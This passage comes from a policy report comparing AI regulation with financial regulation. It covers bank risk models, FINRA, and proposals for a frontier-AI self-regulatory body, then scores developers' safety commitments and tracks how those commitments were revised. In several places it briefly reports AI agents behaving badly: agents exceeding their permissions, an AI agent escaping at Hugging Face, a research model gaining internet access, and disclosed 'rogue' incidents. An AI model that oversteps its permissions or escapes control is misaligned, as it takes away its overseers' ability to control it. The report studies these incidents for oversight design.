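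In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found a similar pattern in syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, particularly when the loan was large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge. These banks' estimates also explained less of the loan's price than better-capitalized banks' estimates did. In a 2014 version of the study, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the gap between banks' average estimates reached one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

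Supervisors can penalise a bank whose risk model proves inaccurate. But Sizova's *Banks' Next Top Model* (2021) compared reported risks with penalties and model revisions, and concluded that the penalties were so weak that banks gained by underreporting their risks.

### Five investment banks volunteer

Unlike German banks, the five largest American investment banks, which traded securities and arranged share and bond sales, had no supervisor with legal authority over their groups as a whole. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated their brokerage subsidiaries, but no law required the parent companies to meet any capital standard, as SEC chairman Christopher Cox explained in a May 2008 speech.

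In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary programme for large investment banks. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined, for two reasons according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The European Union was going to restrict foreign groups that had no group-wide supervisor at home, and members of the programme could use their own mathematical models to calculate their brokerages' capital. In return, each firm let the SEC inspect its whole group and promised to keep capital of at least 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

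Bear Stearns met the capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed. In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by good collateral, and by Sunday the bank had agreed to be sold to JPMorgan Chase with support from the Federal Reserve. It had about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a 3 percent fall in their value would have wiped out that capital. The 10 percent rule allowed this much leverage because it weighted assets by risk instead of counting them at full value.

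SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns was accumulating mortgage securities beyond its internal limits. They also knew that its risk managers were too few, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages and worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. The staff discussed these problems but did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had admitted four of the five banks to the programme before it finished inspecting them. Its staff also let the banks' internal auditors do work on risk controls that the programme's rule reserved for outside auditors.

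The SEC's test assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns, which the SEC supervised, was more realistic on this point and had been planning since 2006 for a crisis in which it could not.

By late September 2008 the programme had no independent members left. Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be bought, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox then closed the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the programme had been flawed from the start because the banks could leave whenever they liked.

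Cox had a reason to blame the programme's legal basis, since the alternative was to blame his own agency. The inspector general's evidence supports both explanations. SEC staff behaved as if they had no mandate to demand more capital from a bank whose capital ratio was above 10 percent, but there is little sign that they tried to use the influence they had.

### Did the programme cause the crisis?

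Many critics say that the SEC removed a limit on borrowing in 2004 and that the banks' debts then rose sharply. Lee Pickard, a former head of the SEC division that ran the programme, blamed the losses at large brokerages on too little capital and "the lack of constraints on the incurring of debt".

The old rule was looser than this account suggests. A brokerage could either keep its debts below 15 times its capital or meet a different test, based mainly on what its customers owed it. The rule applied to the brokerage, not the whole group. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that several of the groups had more debt relative to their capital in 1998 than in 2006.

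Cox had at first blamed Bear Stearns's fall on a sudden loss of confidence in a well-capitalised bank. The SEC Office of Inspector General replied that lenders may have lost confidence because the bank had too little capital. It did not try to determine the cause of the collapse, however, and claimed no direct link to poor supervision. Commercial banks under compulsory supervision, such as Citigroup, also needed rescuing. The programme probably did more harm by failing to stop a dangerous build-up of risk than by causing one.

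### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A supervisor who distrusts a bank's estimate can compare it with an outside one. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely a company or security is to default. Only 0.1 percent of the companies in the German study had such a rating, but underreporting was weaker among them, perhaps because supervisors could check the banks' figures against the ratings.

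Rating agencies also have a conflict of interest, because the organisation selling a bond normally pays for its rating. A seller that expects a low grade can go to another agency. Before the crisis, agencies gave their highest grade to many mortgage securities that later failed. The fees may have influenced those grades, or the agencies may have misjudged house prices, as many investors did.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie isolated the effect of the fees. Moody's already charged issuers in the early 1970s, while S&P charged investors until 1974, when it also began charging issuers. Both agencies rated many of the same bonds, so the researchers could use Moody's grade as a benchmark that would reflect any change in the economy or in the bond itself.

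While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began to pay, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more to gain from generosity. This is good evidence that who paid affected the ratings, although it concerns ordinary company bonds and not the complex securities of 2008.

### A floor under the models

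After the crisis, the Basel Committee still let banks use internal models but limited how much capital the models could save them. Its 2017 agreement sets an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives. The EU has been phasing it in since 2025.

If the standard formula requires €8 million, the floor is €5.8 million. The bank in the earlier example could then save only €290,000 by understating its risk, instead of €900,000. But a floor also penalises a bank whose loans really are very safe, and a bank at the floor gains nothing by measuring its risk more accurately. Sizova's analysis suggests that the recent Basel revisions may make it harder to get truthful reports.

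American rules have been stricter. The largest banks calculate their capital both ways and must meet the higher requirement, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. In March 2026 regulators proposed to abolish the calculation based on banks' own models. They would also cut the main capital requirement by 4.8 percent for the largest banks and 7.8 percent for the smallest group. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to consult on the proposals, with Michael Barr against, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) says capital would remain substantially higher than before the crisis. On 1 December it was preparing to finalise the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge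 Framework*.

The European Central Bank (ECB) still relies on banks' own models and has begun to approve changes to them faster. Since October 2026, a bank can usually start using a revised model soon after applying, if its own control staff confirm that the model meets the rules. The revision can lower the bank's risk weights by no more than 2 percent until inspectors have examined it on site (ECB (2026)).

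### AI developers as their own examiners

A developer that tests whether its model has reached a dangerous level of ability is in much the same position as a bank estimating defaults. A low result saves the developer money, because a high one requires safeguards or delays a release. Developers have more freedom than banks, however. Regulators wrote the formula for German banks, approved their models and set how much capital they had to hold for each result. An AI developer generally chooses the threshold, the test and the consequence itself, as OpenAI did in the framework that it and the Midas Project interpret differently.

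The comparison between banks and AI developers fails because loan defaults are common and AI catastrophes would be rare. A bank that predicts a 1.8 percent default rate for 10,000 loans expects 180 defaults in a year. If 250 borrowers default, chance is an unlikely explanation, and a supervisor can compare other banks' loans to rule out a recession. An AI developer might estimate its yearly risk of catastrophe at one in 1,000. If the true risk were ten times higher, the developer would still have about a 90 percent chance of going a decade without a catastrophe, and by then it would have replaced the model many times. German banks had thousands of defaults to learn from, and their estimates still stayed too low for all five years of the study.

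Regulators could check developers' predictions about smaller failures, which happen more often. A developer could predict how often its agents will exceed their permissions in internal use, and an inspector could compare that figure with the logs. A developer whose predictions about minor failures are badly wrong deserves less trust about major ones, although accurate predictions would prove little about catastrophes.

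Plosser and Santos's method would also work without a catastrophe. Several evaluators could estimate the same model's abilities, and a regulator could check whether the developer's estimate was regularly the lowest. As with bond ratings, it would matter whether the developer paid the other evaluators.

A floor is even easier to adapt. The law could require certain safeguards, such as isolated test environments and protection against theft, for every model above a computing threshold, regardless of the developer's test results. This would add unnecessary costs to some harmless models, just as the Basel floor does to safe loans. A compromise like the ECB's could reduce the delay for updated models. A developer could deploy a new version immediately but keep the old version's limits on tools and permissions until an outside examiner had tested the new one.

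## Securities: FINRA and the proposals to copy it for AI

American stockbrokers answer first to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation funded by their firms, whereas banks that use their own risk models answer directly to a government supervisor. The SEC supervises FINRA and can overrule it.

### How FINRA works

A brokerage must belong to FINRA to deal in securities with the American public. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Public governors cannot have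 a material business relationship with a member firm.

FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers, supervise their staff and guard against money laundering. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often take a few months.

FINRA inspects its member firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2015 FINRA imposed $95.1 million in fines and ordered more than $96 million in restitution, according to *Double Deference in Administrative Law*. It oversaw nearly 4,000 firms at the time, so the fines averaged about $24,000 per firm.

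### How federal control grew

The law that created the SEC in 1934 left stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded but preferably never used. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

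Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power. Many more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions now needed its approval or were open to its review. The SEC could also rewrite those rules, issue its own and enforce federal law directly. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes this as self-regulation gradually becoming federal administration. Any success FINRA has had is therefore evidence for a private body under close government control, and only weak evidence of what an industry would do alone.

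### Nasdaq's missing prices

In the early 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq, the NASD's electronic stock market, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer buys shares at one price, sells them at a slightly higher one and keeps the difference, called the spread. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers had almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Without odd eighths, the spread could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

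Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Dealers in several of the largest shares promptly began to quote odd eighths, and the spreads on those shares fell by about half. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police its dealers, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. Brokerages later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. Thomas notes that the scandal also led the SEC to require more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public.

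The NASD ran the market and had all the quotes, yet two outside academics exposed the pattern. The NASD had little reason to stop wide spreads because they enriched every dealer at the customers' expense, whereas a careless nuclear operator endangers its peers. In AI, the equivalent might be a definition of "serious incident" so narrow that no developer ever has to report one.

### How often brokers reoffend

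In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public register to track misconduct among about 1.2 million current and former American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

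About half of advisers kept their jobs after misconduct, and 44 percent of those who lost theirs found another in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders than usual. The study's count of misconduct includes customer complaints that ended in a settlement, which a firm may pay without being at fault. The study had no comparison group of similar advisers under a purely public regulator, so it is not evidence that the SEC alone would have done better. It was possible only because FINRA makes advisers' records public.

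FINRA's critics say it punishes too lightly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

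Public regulators fail too. The SEC examined Bernard Madoff's business several times and missed the largest Ponzi scheme on record. The private regulators of his brokerage also missed it.

### Four proposals between April and July 2026

Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI on 29 April. Its compulsory rules would remove the advantage a developer gains by skipping tests. Thomas suggested giving legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, the association most leading developers already belong to, and placing it under a new federal agency.

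Google took up the idea on 25 June (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with a board of independent and industry directors. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own safety framework. Once a year, outside auditors would check this by reviewing a predefined set of documents. The developer could correct problems before the auditors' report became final, and the report would stay confidential. Because such an audit covers only documents, Boeing's paperwork might have passed one even though MCAS depended on a single sensor. However, Google expects the audits to cover the models themselves once the FARO has developed technical standards.

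Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a version centred on testing on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers give a standards body access to their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities and signs of deception, update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually keep some of them secret from developers. It could also coordinate a slowdown. Participation would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable, and then compulsory for any frontier model released in the United States. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that the plan needed a clear route from the voluntary stage to the compulsory one.

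Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Eastland and Cook write in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the new regulator would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials hoped the plan would satisfy both AI companies that disliked June's improvised restrictions and Wall Street firms that feared AI-assisted hacking.

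Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes technology regulation but preferred the proposal to direct government control. But a review before release would not cover models that developers use only internally.

### Thomas's design

The proposals of June and July left most of the institution undefined, so on 30 July Thomas published a fuller design, which also revised the April version. Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The supervising agency would update this threshold and later replace it with a test of what models can do. It could also require a company to join if the company had structured itself to avoid the rules. Thomas would not let the SRO set the threshold, because existing members could use it to burden or exclude rivals.

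Thomas's April proposal would have given each developer a seat on the board. In the July design, developers elect a smaller number of industry governors, and independent governors outnumber them by two or three. Governors serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them.

The SRO's technical staff would draft rules and the agency would have to approve them. If the agency asked for a rule and the SRO missed the deadline or responded inadequately, the agency could write the rule itself. Thomas expects this threat to keep the SRO working, since developers would prefer to write the rules themselves.

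A separate examination staff would audit developers' work, from selecting training data to monitoring released models. Models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests, which would close the gap in Hassabis's plan. The SRO would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, and the agency would focus on large fines and suspensions. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency and then to a federal court.

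Companies that supply computing power would fund the SRO through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. If the levy applied to $200 billion of spending on computing, a rate of 0.1 percent would raise $200 million, enough to employ 200 such engineers but cover no other expenses. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates so that developers could not cut off the SRO's funding after an unwelcome decision.

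Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote on them. American companies could run an open-weight model only if the agency had tested and registered it. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still use an unregistered one.

Congress could in principle give a government agency the same advantages, such as high pay, industry funding and quick rulemaking, but Thomas thinks it never will. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a partial counterexample. It gets its funding from fees those banks pay and sets its own pay scale, but it does not pay anyone $1 million and must follow the usual rulemaking procedures.

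### Would developers control it?

FINRA has thousands of members with conflicting interests, and no single firm can dominate them. An AI body might have only a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier for officials and the public to watch, and that compliance would cost little compared with the billions a frontier model already costs, so rules would do little to keep newcomers out.

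The procedure for choosing governors looks like a weak point. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, so a candidate would need majority support from both the independent governors and the industry governors. Suppose the board has 11 independent governors and nine from industry. Five industry governors could block every candidate they considered too strict, and two vacancies among the independent governors would end the independent majority. The agency could veto candidates but not install its own. Congress could fix this by letting the agency fill any seat left empty for a few months.

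Thomas also expects developers to demand enforcement against one another, because each rule burdens some of them more than others. This is plausible when one developer breaks a rule that the rest obey, but the Nasdaq dealers had no reason to complain about a practice they all profited from. Expulsion is also a less credible threat in AI. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without most investors noticing, whereas an SRO that expelled one of four leading developers would cut off a large part of the market.

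Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that a majority of public governors is enough protection, because the governors' interests can drift over time. They would instead divide the funding by purpose. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means, and developers would pay for shared testing tools. Research institutions and nonprofits would carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to commit access and funding together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

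They also point to a problem FINRA has never had. A test that finds a new way to break into computers produces information a hostile government would want, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Its examiners would also have no settled method of measurement, whereas someone examining a brokerage can compare its trades with account records.

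### Private power and the Constitution

American courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if a public agency keeps the final authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviewed the case. Thomas's design is meant to satisfy this doctrine by requiring the agency to approve every rule and allowing the agency to enforce the rules itself.

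Frazier sees a dilemma in this. A loosely supervised private body exercises public power without accountability, but tight supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Delay matters most in an emergency, when an SRO that had to wait for its supervisor could not stop a dangerous model quickly. But the agency could hold the emergency power itself and leave testing and routine audits to the SRO.

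Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials were not appointed in the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for officials with real executive power. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group that made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

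Morgan thinks the board of an SRO is unlawful because the president cannot remove it, but this is the feature Thomas likes most. Thomas relies on a private board because, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

Congress could copy the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors. The SEC appoints the board's members. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld this method of appointment but struck down the rule that shielded the members from removal. An AI board built the same way would be legally safer but less politically independent.

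### One body or several

Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. A body for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing AI testing office, would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all evaluators. The government would either issue fines, suspensions and orders to hand over information itself or promptly review them before they took effect.

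Specialised bodies could develop better tests, and comparing their results might reveal a lenient body. Frazier admits that developers might seek out the easiest evaluator and relies on the common minimum to prevent this. But an escape by an AI agent spans more than one field. The break-in at Hugging Face was both a hacking incident and a loss of control, and no existing department specialises in loss of control. Several bodies would also compete for the few people able to test frontier models.

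Steele, who would give an SRO only a narrow role, also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. The 2008 financial crisis supports the case for a narrow role. The brokerages inside Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers belonged to FINRA, but FINRA was not responsible for limiting risk across each group as a whole, and the SEC's programme for doing so was voluntary. An AI body that examined only frontier developers could similarly overlook companies that build agents on other firms' models.

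Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency that would also deal with competition and surveillance. Thomas deliberately limits the proposed SRO to catastrophic risks. The two bodies could coexist, but Congress may not have the patience to create both.

### The bills before Congress

Hassabis wanted the new body to be operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In September Trump obtained a voluntary accord from technology companies, which left Congress to decide on compulsory membership. In early December the body Hassabis wanted was still one of several proposals.

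Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would use licensed private companies instead of a single SRO. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by amuse on X, describes the bill's tiers. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they had followed it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough, including for internal use.

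This is close to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. Thomas objects that the government's checks on the verifiers would duplicate their work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to act on weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks private audits are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

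Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent grave risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend the model. Anthropic has a clear interest in this clause, because it lost 18 days of sales to the June order, which no judge had approved. But the clause would also provide stated conditions for blocking a model, which the June order lacked.

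| Proposal | Who assesses the model or developer | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas's SRO | The SRO's own examiners | The supervising agency, in serious cases |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The Commerce Department, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| National AI Charter Act | Federal testing facilities | A federal authority, by refusing approval |

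The last of these is a plan by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, to license AI companies much as the government licenses national banks. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. The plan is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

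Other proposals go further or cover less. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order them to do so after certain catastrophes. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that the government's standards institute lead a process for testing models.

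Both parties support some mandatory safety rules. But Democrats control Congress and Trump can veto its bills, so the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. AP reports that some Republicans may vote with the Democrats, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

A plan to put an AI watchdog under the SEC would probably also have to pass the Senate Banking Committee. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, is likely to become chair in January. She has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokerages that fund it.

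## What AI developers have promised and done

While Congress debates these plans, no industry body can fine or expel an American AI developer. Most rules on frontier models are still promises developers made themselves, and only a few laws, such as SB 53, back them with penalties. The chemical industry has a longer record of such promises.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Every chemical company's reputation suffered, because most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices on pollution, accidents and workers' safety that every member had to adopt. But each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a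 "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A decade after the launch, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This removes any improvement that a whole branch shared.

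Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies. Because emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, an association that looked only at its own members would probably have seen great progress and credited the programme.

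King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection, because membership made a careless company look careful and could help in court after an accident. They contrast this with INPO, whose members knew that the NRC could act if peer pressure failed. Their study covers only emissions, so members may have improved in other ways.

From 2005 the association required its members to get outside certification. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

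These results cast doubt on the hope that outside auditors will make promises work. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the more successful programmes often use outside checkers, but that effective ones also discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups. Certification may have disappointed because it mainly checked whether a company had the right management procedures, which it can have without polluting less. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but still gives no figure for non-members as a comparison.

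### Scoring the promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased models from theft, but nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

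In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies based on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

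A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guarded its models well but didn't disclose it would also score zero. Some signatories hardly develop models. The scores also can't show that a company acted because of its promise, since it might have tested its models anyway.

Twelve developers made more detailed promises in the safety frameworks they published after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these documents on 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Many developers wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as a pause, or would take it "as appropriate", and they often didn't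 make clear who would make the final decision.

The criteria are demanding for such a young industry. But a developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so developers could make up much of the shortfall without new science. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes.

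The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is also meant to cover conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe all failed. On existential safety, which includes a company's plans for controlling much more powerful systems, no company scored above a D+.

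The institute campaigns on AI risk, chose the experts, and gives companies credit for answering its survey, so the grades partly reflect the institute's view of what a responsible company does. The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades, because three groups using different methods all put either OpenAI or Anthropic first.

### Rewriting the promises

A score describes a promise on one date, and developers can change their frameworks whenever they like. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. When developers materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it in 75 percent of cases. They also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes, that share falls to a little under half.

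Zhu then checked whether each developer's own account of its revisions made clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64 percent of the changes it did not, and for 30 percent it did not even mention the general topic. Developers failed to make the change clear more often when they weakened a commitment (70 percent) than when they strengthened one (52 percent). Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger level as AI that substantially speeds up research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. It later removed both the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its levels.

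Zhu used Claude models for much of the study's classification, and no second person repeated the work independently. This is a weakness, especially because Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study. But different models reached similar totals, and Zhu published every judgement with the text behind it, so developers can point to any they think are wrong.

SB 53 requires large developers that change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The share of changes that went unannounced was no lower in the five revisions after the law took effect (67 percent) than in the three before it (60 percent). A company can write a long justification without listing what it changed, so Zhu would require such a list.

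The largest retreat came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework withdrew the company's commitment to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Of the 86 material changes Zhu counted, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 26 added one and four strengthened one. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but readers could not have learned of 58 of the changes from that explanation. Nor did the company publish a marked-up copy, though it had done so for most other revisions.

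The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some of the four now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

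Developers have a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from a less careful company. In the two-developer race described earlier, a developer that commits to testing regardless of what its rival does loses. But when companies' frameworks depend on what their competitors do, they can also all loosen at once, with each company citing the others as justification.

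### Developers that did stop

Some of the same companies then paused work without having promised to. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

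On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model to improve security and alignment. It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

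These decisions required some sacrifice from the companies. If Goldstein and Salib are right that a leading developer is only about six months ahead of its followers, a six-week delay gives up nearly a quarter of the lead. In June, by the Future of Life Institute's account, both companies had endorsed slowing down only if several developers in several countries stopped together, and neither had offered to go first. Anthropic's delay goes further than its position in June.

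The delay may not have improved safety much, however. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The pauses complicate Zhu's evidence, because a company that weakens its written promise may still show some restraint. But the company chose when each pause began and what would end it. Regulators, rivals and investors can't plan around a pause the company hasn't promised, and a rival that might have matched a binding commitment has little reason to match a voluntary pause.

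Developers have also published more about their failures than the law required. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and Anthropic had described its four break-ins in detail. Airlines needed years and a neutral collector of reports to become this open. But OpenAI's 19 cases are far fewer than the roughly 80 losses of control that California cites, and only the company knows how it chose which to publish.

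### The White House accord

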